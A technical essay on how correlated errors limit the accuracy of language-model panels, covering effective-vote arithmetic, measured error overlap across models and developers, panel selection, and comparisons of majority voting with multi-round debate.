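Error correlation, ρ, measures how much agents tend to be wrong on the same questions. An agent's result is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every agent is right with probability p, each result has variance p(1 − p). The covariance of two agents' results is the probability that both are right minus p², which is what that probability would be if the agents were independent. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p) gives ρ, which is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that are always right or wrong together.

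The variance of the group average follows by adding up the terms. With N agents there are N variances of p(1 − p) and N(N − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), counting each pair in both orders. Dividing the sum by N² gives

Variance of the average = p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For independent agents the bracket equals 1, and the variance keeps falling as the group grows. For correlated agents, it never falls below ρp(1 − p). The effective number of votes is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance:

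Effective votes = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For any positive ρ, this number never exceeds 1/ρ, however many agents join.

| Error correlation ρ | Effective votes from 9 agents | Effective votes from 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Even a modest correlation between errors greatly reduces the benefit of a large group. At ρ = 0.10, 100 agents are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Errors that start out independent can also become correlated. *Accuracy, rationality and specialization in a generalized model of collective navigation* describes simulated groups whose members watch one another's direction of travel. This makes the members more alike, which reduces the number of independent samples the group represents.

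### Nine agents with a shared misconception

In the nine-agent example, suppose that 15% of questions touch on a misconception that all the agents picked up in training. On these misleading questions, each agent is right only 20% of the time. On the remaining 85%, which are ordinary questions, each is right about 90.6% of the time. Individual accuracy is unchanged:

0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.906 = 0.80

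Within each type of question, the agents still err independently. Their errors are correlated overall because one agent's mistake makes it more likely that the question is misleading, and therefore that the others are wrong too. The probability that two given agents are both right is

0.15 × 0.20² + 0.85 × 0.906² = 0.7035

Two independent agents would both be right with probability 0.64. The difference is 0.0635, and dividing it by p(1 − p) = 0.16 gives ρ = 0.397. The nine agents therefore provide about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more agents of this kind would not raise that number above about 2.5.

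Applying the binomial formula separately to the two types of question gives the accuracy of the vote. On ordinary questions, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. On misleading ones, it is right only when at least five agents avoid the misconception, which happens 2% of the time. Overall, the vote is right on about 85% of questions instead of 98%.

| Errors per 1,000 questions | One agent | Vote of nine |
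|---|---|---|
| 850 ordinary questions | 80 | Fewer than 1 |
| 150 misleading questions | 120 | 147 |
| Total | 200 | 148 |

The vote almost eliminates the agents' scattered errors but makes their shared error more frequent, lowering accuracy on misleading questions from 20% to 2%. Someone who asks mostly about the subject of the misconception would therefore do better with a single agent, although neither option would be reliable.

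Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If the nine agents were independent, a majority of seven or more would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Here such a majority is right only 88% of the time, because at least seven agents choose the wrong answer on 74% of misleading questions. Unanimous answers also become more common, rising from 13% to 37% of questions, but an auditor cannot tell from the agreement alone which of them are wrong.

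### When a smaller group is more accurate

The nine-agent example has the same structure as a model of animal groups in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014). The animals must choose the better of two food patches by following a smell in the water. Each animal samples the smell separately and the group follows the majority, but the current affects them all. With probability g, the current raises every animal's chance of being right from r to r + ε, and otherwise it lowers everyone's chance to r − ε. A very large group approaches perfect accuracy only if r − ε is above one half. If r − ε is below one half, the group is right when the current is favourable and wrong when it isn't, so its accuracy is g.

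Our nine agents correspond to r = 0.553, ε = 0.353 and g = 0.85. Accuracy is 80% for one agent, 84.4% for three, 85.3% for seven and 85.2% for nine, then slowly declines toward a limit of 85% as more agents are added. The loss from adding agents beyond seven is too small to matter, and so is most of the gain from adding agents beyond three.

Kao and Couzin found a much stronger advantage for small groups in a model with two cues. Each animal reads one cue independently, such as a faint smell, while the other cue, such as a landmark, looks the same to everyone. Suppose the smell is right 80% of the time and the landmark 60%, and each animal follows the smell with probability 0.6 and otherwise the landmark. One animal is then right 72% of the time. When the landmark is wrong, only the animals that follow the smell and read it correctly vote for the right answer. They average 48% of the group,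 just short of a majority, so in a very large group the majority vote matches the landmark. Accuracy is 78% for seven animals, 74% for 101 and 64% for 1,001, and approaches the landmark's 60% as the group grows.

Small groups do better here because of chance. When the landmark is wrong, a group of seven still has a 46% chance that at least four members follow the smell and read it correctly. In a very large group, the share who do so is almost always close to 48%, and the vote fails. If the animals followed the smell often enough to raise the expected share above one half, chance would hurt small groups and larger groups would do better.

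A cue's value therefore depends on the size of the group as well as on how often the cue is right. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* examines this point in a model of learning. A single animal does better with a cue that is right 80% of the time than with one that is right 60% of the time. But if 101 animals read the 60% cue independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time, while a group that relies on a shared 80% cue is still right 80% of the time.

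When Kao and Couzin gave equal weight to every combination of parameters, very large groups approached perfect accuracy in 31% of cases in the two-cue model, one third of cases in the model with the current, and 7.6% of cases when both effects were combined. These percentages are shares of the parameter combinations in the models, not estimates of how often such conditions occur in nature or in language model panels. Small groups are not a general remedy either, because in the model with the current, the best size was usually either one animal or as many as possible. A moderate size was best only in a narrow range of conditions.

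Dividing a large group into subgroups can have an effect similar to shrinking it. According to *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, the division discards some of the members' information, which can raise accuracy when a shared cue would otherwise dominate the decision. If the nine agents vote in three subgroups of three and the majority of the subgroups decides, accuracy rises only from 85.2% to 85.3%.

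### Why the correlation does not settle the vote

Two panels with the same individual accuracy and the same ρ can have very different voting results, so measuring ρ is not enough to work out how accurate a vote will be. The formula for effective votes describes how noisy the group average is, whereas a majority vote depends on whether more than half of the agents are right.

In each of the following cases, every agent is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.397, so nine agents provide 2.2 effective votes.

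| How the errors are shared | Vote of nine | Very large group |
|---|---|---|
| On 39.7% of questions, all agents copy one answer that is right 80% of the time; on the rest they answer independently | 91% | 92% |
| On 15% of questions, a misconception leaves each agent right 20% of the time | 85% | 85% |
| On 38.6% of questions, each agent is right 48.2% of the time; on the rest it is always right | 79% | 61% |

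When the agents sometimes copy one answer, the vote still helps because they answer the other questions independently. In the last case, the vote of nine is slightly less accurate than a single agent, and adding more agents makes it much worse. This is because each agent is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on the difficult questions, so the vote of a large enough group is almost certain to be wrong on them.

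The accuracy of a large group depends on how many questions most agents tend to get wrong, which cannot be worked out from ρ. Because ρ combines the number of difficult questions with how badly the agents do on them, a few questions that nearly everyone fails can produce the same ρ as many questions on which agents do slightly worse than guessing.

Anyone who wants to calculate accuracy from a correlation therefore has to add an assumption about how errors are shared. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that each language model has a hidden score on every question, partly its own and partly common to all the models, and that it errs when the score falls below a threshold. Questions then vary smoothly in difficulty instead of falling into two types. If each model is right with probability α and the hidden scores have correlation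 r, the error rate of an unlimited ensemble approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The floor is above zero whenever r is positive, even with the best possible method of combining the answers.

In this formula, r is the correlation between the hidden scores, so it differs from ρ, which measures the correlation between whether the answers are right. With α = 0.80, a ρ of 0.397 corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and the error floor is 14.5%. A designer who mistakenly entered 0.397 for r would get a floor of 9% and overestimate how accurate the ensemble can be.

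A designer can avoid these assumptions by giving the nine agents test questions with known answers, ideally over several runs, and counting how many agents are right on each question. The counts show how often the majority is wrong and whether the margin is narrow or wide. However, the results depend on which questions are chosen. If the test set in our example contained no misleading questions, the agents would look independent, each would appear to be right 90.6% of the time, and the vote would score 99.9%.

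## Measuring shared errors among language models and choosing which to combine

If nine copies of one model share its misconceptions, nine different models might make a better panel, depending on how much their errors differ. Researchers have measured this on several hundred models since 2025 and found that even models from rival developers share many errors. Mixing models can improve a vote, but the vote is often less accurate than the panel's best member alone.

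### Measuring the overlap

To measure shared errors, the designer first collects questions that have known answers and resemble those the panel will face. Each model answers every question separately, and the designer records both the answer and whether it was right.

The next step is to count how often two models are wrong together and compare the count with what their accuracy alone predicts. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and err independently, both are wrong on a share p₁p₂ of the questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the actual share as

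P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the error correlation. The designer counts everything in this equation except ρ and then solves for it. Two of the nine agents with the shared misconception both err on about 104 of 1,000 questions, against 40 if they were independent, which matches the ρ of 0.40 found earlier.

If two models both get a two-option question wrong, they must have given the same answer. With more options, their wrong answers may differ, and the correct answer can still win a vote when errors are spread over several wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore counted how often two models chose the same option on questions both got wrong. Models that picked wrong options at random would agree on a third of such questions with four options, and on a ninth with ten.

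Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low bar. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the expected agreement from how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. They then rescale the result:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

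A κ of 0 means that two models share wrong answers as often as expected, and a κ of 1 means that they always do. The correction helps a designer compare pairs of models, but it matters less for predicting a vote, because a tempting wrong answer misleads the panel regardless of why it is tempting.

Last, the designer counts and reads the questions that every model gets wrong, because an error in the answer key looks the same as an error that all the models share. In Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, all 15 models missed five of 305 multiple-choice questions. One of the five asked about a document missing from the prompt, and another depended on a contested legal doctrine. But bad questions rarely explain most of the overlap in errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough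 numerical estimates and flagged 5.5% of the answers in its answer key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

### How alike the errors are

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using answers that two public leaderboards had collected. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, against 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On the other, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and two wrong models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

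Models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often, by 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy.

The pattern holds for 2026 models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that picked the better of two responses written by other models. On 400 pairs with a known right choice, the judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three provided only 1.4 effective votes. Five small open-weight models were less accurate, at 66%, but their errors were also less correlated, at 0.20.

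The three frontier judges made errors together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The ratio is high partly because they seldom err. With error rates of 8%, two independent judges would both be wrong on just 0.6% of pairs. Accurate models might also share errors because they miss only the hardest questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models had found each pair, and the correlation among frontier judges barely changed. The cause remains unknown, because a pair could be hard for strong models without being unusually hard for weak ones.

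*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes, the same as in our made-up panel of nine agents with a shared misconception. All nine models were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, compared with less than one item in 1,000 if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

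People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. But the same nine judges provided only 2.0 effective votes on a different task with clearer right answers. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

### Whether different developers help

Choosing models from different developers is the simplest way to seek independent errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a clear benefit from this when using 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shopping. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a smaller benefit among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

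| Study | Error correlation, same developer or model family | Error correlation, different ones |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Even the largest difference in the table would raise a nine-model panel only from 1.7 effective votes to 2.4. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, effective votes fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. In the Colombian law test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Similar ability seems to contribute to shared errors about as much as a shared developer does.

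A lower correlation may also do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of each of 15 open-weight models to judge whether a claim was true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between the classifiers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. This is because, in the equation for joint errors, lowering ρ doesn't change the p₁p₂ term, and pairing a good model with a less accurate one increases that term.

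Combining different models is still better than combining copies of one model. In the test with numerical estimates, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models. Thirty answers are therefore equivalent to 1.1 independent answers if they all come from one model, and to 1.65 if each comes from a different model.

### Questions that every model misses

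A vote cannot choose an answer that no member gave. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, a vote among their answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. The same limit applies to a router, a program that sends each question to the model predicted to do best. It need not apply to a debate, where agents can write new answers.

Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 developers, from GPT-5.5 down to small open-weight models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best model scored 83.6%, so a vote or router could improve on it by at most 11.2 points.

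Pairwise correlations gave too low an estimate of β, the share of problems that every model fails. Chen fitted the hidden-score model that Turkmen and colleagues use for their error floor, and it predicted that all 67 language models would fail on 2.1% of the problems. The hidden-score model had matched the error patterns of 12 language models well in Turkmen and colleagues' tests. The underestimate grew as Chen added language models, so a designer with a large pool should count joint failures directly.

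Question format also changes β. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, 52 models never all failed the same question. Guessing helps to explain this, because 52 models choosing at random among four options would all miss a question only about three times in ten million. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, every model failed the same 10, or 12.7%. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how much a panel could gain on open questions.

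Much of the possible gain from choosing among models is hard to achieve. Chen tested four routers on a pool of 15 models. The best one achieved 9% of the possible gain, a result compatible with no gain, and the other three achieved no gain or lowered accuracy.

### When a vote beats its best member

In the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, since models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Unequal ability also contributed. The models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and averaged about 75%, so the vote beat the average model by almost ten points, and only the top four models scored higher than the vote.

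The nine-agent example leaves out this problem because its agents are all equally accurate. A vote of three shows what changes when they are not. The other two members can overrule the best one only by agreeing against it, so

gain over the best member = P(best wrong, others both right) − P(best right, others both wrong)

Suppose three models decide by majority vote. The best is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 80% of the time, and all three err independently. The other two correct the best model's wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.4% of questions and outvote its right answer on 0.9 × 0.2² = 3.6%, so the vote is right 92.8% of the time. If the other two are each right only 70% of the time, these figures become 4.9% and 8.1%, and the vote's accuracy falls to 86.8%. The vote is as accurate as the best model alone when the other two are each right 75% of the time. Shared errors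 can make the vote less accurate than the best model even when the other two are above that threshold. If two 80% models always give the same answer, they outvote the 90% model whenever they disagree with it, and the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, calculated this gain for every possible group of three on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models | Groups of three | Vote beats the best member |
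|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 30 | 4,060 | 9.95% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22 | 1,540 | 4.68% |
| MuSiQue (questions about supplied documents) | 20 | 1,140 | 0.61% |

On average, the other two members replaced a right answer with a wrong one about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. These percentages cover all combinations, including many that no designer would choose. They also apply only if the designer already knows which member is best. When Kim used half of the questions to pick the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote won in 16%, 13% and 3% of groups.

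Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, which tested 23 models on three sets of difficult science questions. Adding models to a group nearly always lowered its score relative to its best member. Groups drawn from a single model family did best by this standard. This seems to contradict the advice to mix developers, but in most cases these groups still scored below their best member, only by less than other groups did.

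Mixing works better among models of similar accuracy. Chen took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% and compared groups of three different models with three answers from the best one. The mixed groups scored 2.7 points higher on average and came out ahead in all 60 splits of the data. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

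The same condition holds in Hossain and colleagues' results. They combined six frontier judges with five small ones, which raised the panel to 3.8 effective votes. On the 400 pairs where the frontier judges were far more accurate than the small ones, this mixed panel scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored voting as a panel of three. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, those three judges individually averaged 71% and the small ones 65%. The mixed panel scored 71.3% on these pairs and the panel of three scored 68.0%, a difference of ten pairs.

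### Selecting for accuracy and difference

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models err independently, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a slightly weaker model may add more to the group than a stronger one. Their selection method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen.

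On medical questions, the method first selected GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than other OpenAI models. This group of five had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a group of the five most accurate models. Another method, which put more weight on avoiding similar answers, selected the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

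Turkmen and colleagues combined each group's replies using a table instead of a plain majority vote. They built the table from labelled questions, and it showed which answer was usually right for each pattern of replies. Five models can produce 32 patterns on a true/false question, but 12 models can produce 4,096, many of which never appear in the labelled data. Using all 12 models therefore made the results worse.

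*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) rated teams of three drawn from 11 open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ratings combined accuracy, how much the members' errors differed, and how differently the members spread their confidence over the answer options. The best formula gave the two measures of difference weights of only 0.13 and 0.05, against 1 for accuracy. The teams it chose scored 3.6 points higher than random teams, but choosing on accuracy alone gave a gain of 2.8 points.

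Tieman and Markou looked for a way to measure how much models differ without an answer key. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and tested how well a compression program could shrink two models' replies together. Replies with similar structure compress better as a pair. Length and choice of characters also affect compression, so they subtracted the result expected from the same replies with their bytes shuffled. On all ten benchmarks, models that differed more on this measure were slightly less likely to share wrong answers. Under a majority vote, groups of five models chosen to differ gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable random groups. Some of the avoided errors became questions without a majority, so the gain in right answers was smaller than the drop in wrong ones.

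| Selection method | Accuracy | Comparison group | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkmen and colleagues, medical questions | 83.7% | 83.0%, five most accurate models | 0.7 |
| Turkmen and colleagues, general knowledge | 85.6% | 85.0%, four most accurate models | 0.6 |
| *Which Models Work Well Together?* | 75.5% | 74.7%, three most accurate models | 0.8 |
| Tieman and Markou | 72.4% | 71.6%, equally capable random groups | 0.8 |

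Larger gains may come from choosing models with hindsight. *BioEVAL* (2026) searched for the best five-model vote on 359 bioengineering questions and found one that scored 92.5%, compared with 90.0% for the best single model. The winning group included a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The search used the same questions as the test, so the 2.5-point gain is an upper limit on its benefit.

Kim's audit tested whether measures of diversity predict the gain from voting once the members' accuracy is taken into account. One measure, the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with low accuracy, so a designer who maximises it will mostly pick weak models.

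The share of questions on which two models are both wrong was more useful. For three models, let D be the average of this share over the three pairs, F the share that all three miss, and B the accuracy of the best member. Adding up the pairs counts a question once if two models miss it and three times if all three do. The vote fails on either kind, so its error rate is 3D − 2F, and

gain over the best member = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

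For three agents with the shared misconception in our example, D is 0.1035 and F is 0.0775. The vote is right 84.4% of the time, 4.4 percentage points more often than one agent. The plus sign before F means that, for a given D, a vote does better if the errors are concentrated on questions that all three members miss, because each of those questions counts as only one error for the vote.

This arithmetic guarantees some link between joint errors and the vote's gain. Kim found correlations between the two of −0.40, −0.52 and −0.18 on the three benchmarks after adjusting for the accuracy of the best member and the average member. Adjusting for all three members' accuracies weakened them to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07, and the last could be zero. Joint errors therefore help in choosing among models of similar accuracy, but they are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy first.

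### Why the same evidence supports opposite advice

Combining models can help even when they share errors. In *SynthAVE*, 21 judge configurations were worth only 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every single judge. Kohli's nine models scored 72.0% as a panel, compared with an average of 67.5% individually. At least one member of a mixed group usually gives the correct answer, so a better way of choosing among the answers could improve accuracy much more. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) found that the method of combining answers determined whether diversity helped, and that having a judge pick one answer beat merging them on all 42 of its tasks.

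The panel looks less useful when compared with its best member. Kohli's best judge scored 71.8%, so the panel's advantage was negligible, and on three other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Using a model to choose among answers does not reliably find the right one. Marjanović and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b choose among the models' answers, and most mixed groups still scored below their best member.

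Most of the disagreement comes from what the vote is compared with. Voting protects well against relying on a mediocre model, but it is seldom the best choice when one model is clearly the strongest. A designer with labelled questions should find the strongest model, look for others that score within a few points of it, and prefer those that share the fewest errors. The designer should then confirm that the vote beats the strongest model on new questions, ideally with the same number of model calls for both.

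### Without labelled answers

Labelling a small sample is usually worth the effort. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilised after about 200 items. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples from each of eight new datasets to choose among four voting rules, and their method selected a plain majority vote every time. But samples of this size can't rule out rare joint failures. Chen found none in 130 questions, which is still compatible with a rate of up to 3%.

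Statistical methods can also estimate each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement alone. The standard method, Dawid–Skene, assumes that, for any given right answer, the models' errors are independent, so it counts shared errors as evidence of skill. In Kohli's tests, it scored 1.3 points below a plain vote on one dataset and 0.8 points above it on another.

Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labeled answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model two opposite claims, one at a time, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share at least six errors. For our two-option question, the designer can ask each agent two separate questions, whether A is right and whether B is right.

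The test misses a shared error when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted. The test would probably miss the misconception in the nine-agent example, so a panel can pass the test and still fail on misleading questions.

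A designer who cannot label any examples cannot tell which model is best for the task. It is then reasonable to take a vote among models with similar public benchmark scores, and Tieman and Markou's measure can help to pick the ones that differ most. Even when these models agree, the designer still needs to check their answer against a source or a tool if a mistake would be serious.

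## Deciding between one vote and several rounds of debate

The agents on a panel can vote straight away or read one another's answers first. The voter model describes what happens when agents copy their peers' answers regardless of quality. Debate is worth the extra rounds only if it gives better results than this kind of copying.

### What copying alone achieves

Suppose k of N agents hold the right answer, and at each step one randomly chosen agent copies one randomly chosen peer. The number of right agents rises by one if a wrong agent copies a right one, which has probability

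(N − k)/N × k/(N − 1)

It falls by one if a right agent copies a wrong one, which has probability

k/N × (N − k)/(N − 1)

The two probabilities are equal, so the expected share of right agents stays at k/N. Copying continues until the group is unanimous, when the share is either 1 or 0. The expected final share therefore equals the chance that the group ends unanimous and right, so that chance is also k/N. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018) derives the same result, which also holds if all the agents copy at once.

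In the nine-agent example, k/N averages 0.80, so copying until all agents agree gives the right answer 80% of the time, the same as one agent. An independent vote is right 98% of the time. When the agents split five to four, a vote always picks the majority's answer, but copying ends on that answer only five times in nine. Even if every agent copies a random peer just once before voting, the vote's accuracy falls to 93%. An average of 7.2 agents are still right, but the number varies more from question to question and falls below five more often.

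If the agents share the misconception described earlier, the vote scores 85% and copying still scores 80%. On the misleading questions alone, copying outscores the vote 20% to 2%, but only because it preserves a single agent's accuracy.

These results assume that every agent reads every other. Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel showed in *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks* that when some agents have more links than others, the plain average can drift, but an average that weights each agent by its number of links stays constant. If eight agents are linked only to a ninth in the centre, and one agent updates at a time, the formula in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) gives the central agent half the total weight. Equally accurate agents would still score 80%, but the result would depend far more on the central agent.

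### Debate as a martingale

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved a similar result for a model of debate. Each agent holds a weight for every option, and its chance of choosing an option is that option's share of the total weight. An agent with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one is right 80% of the time. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an option's weight for every answer it sees for that option, including its own. The weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding the counts is a Bayesian update.

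Take an agent with total weight A that is right with probability p. If it sees n answers, each right with probability p, its expected chance of being right in the next round is

(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

Suppose each of nine agents starts with a weight of 4 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, which gives it a 0.80 chance of being right. On average, 7.2 of the nine answers will be right, so after an agent adds all nine to its weights, its expected chance of being right is (4 + 7.2) / (5 + 9) = 0.80. Each agent's chance of being right is therefore a martingale, which means that on average it neither improves nor worsens from round to round.

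The proof requires each agent to be as likely to be right as the agents whose answers it sees are on average. This condition holds if identical agents all read one another, or if every agent works alone. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring, because after one round they have seen different answers.

More importantly, the theorem assumes that right and wrong answers count equally. Its agents count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so it shows that debate must involve more than counting to make the agents more accurate. It cannot show that real debate is useless.

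The theorem also concerns each agent's accuracy, which can stay the same while the vote's accuracy falls. In the example with weights of 4 and 1, each agent is still right 80% of the time after a round of debate, but the vote is right about 96% of the time, down from 98% before the debate. The agents err together more often because all nine have updated on the same answers.

### Seven benchmarks

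Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, using five copies of one model. The vote counted each copy's first answer, and the debate added two rounds of revision before a final vote. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Single agent | Two-round debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
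| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Judging which reply is more helpful or harmless (HH-RLHF) | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

Debate won on four tasks, tied on one and lost on two. Its wins were small, with a difference of only two questions out of 126 on formal logic. Debate's average was lower than the vote's mostly because of arithmetic. Without that task, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B favored voting more clearly. The vote averaged 72.4% and debate 69.3%, and debate won only on formal logic and HH-RLHF. In tests of Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4 on a few of the tasks, the vote and two-round debate differed by about a point or less.

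The agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round on most tasks, as the theorem predicts, but a martingale does not describe the losses on arithmetic and formal logic well. On arithmetic, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent was right 81% of the time, while the debating agents averaged 54% in the first recorded round and then stayed near 50%. On formal logic, the debating agents' average fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds.

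Some of these differences may come from how the researchers collected the answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted GSM8K answers using the method from Du and colleagues' original debate experiments, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The large gains in early reports on debate may therefore be partly due to the scoring program failing to read some of the agents' first answers.

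### Right answers that agents abandon

In the theorem, the gains and losses from debate balance on average. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested this in practice with ten groups of three agents, each group a different combination drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. After two rounds of debate, more answers had switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonsenseQA, all ten groups did worse than a vote on their first answers, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Seven of the ten also did worse on the MMLU exam, but six did better on GSM8K.

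Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer agreed with them. Promising agents a reward for correct answers in the prompt did not reduce these switches, and in many cases they increased.

Counting how many agents switch answers can be misleading when most agents start out right, because the group has more right answers to lose than to gain. Suppose 80 of 100 agents are right. If 5% of the right agents switch to a wrong answer and 15% of the wrong agents switch to the right one, the group loses four right answers and gains three, even though the wrong agents were three times as likely to switch. A designer should record both the number and the rate of switches in each direction.

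Newer models seem to make better use of what they read. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran debates with 23 open-weight models, from Qwen3-0.6B to the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout. Agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and abandoned a right one in 4.0%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed flat.

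### Counting the same number of responses

Debate is best compared with a vote that uses the same amount of computation, because extra votes might improve the result as much as debate does. Three agents that answer once and revise twice produce nine responses, so the fair comparison is a vote of nine. In our example with independent errors, going from three votes to nine adds eight points, which debate would have to match. With the shared misconception, it adds less than one point. The more the agents' errors overlap, the less debate has to improve the result to match a larger vote.

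Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with a vote of nine. The two were indistinguishable on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and the vote scored 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) because each agent had to reread its peers' replies. Eighty teams of three different models also scored 1.0 point lower when they debated than when the same models supplied nine votes.

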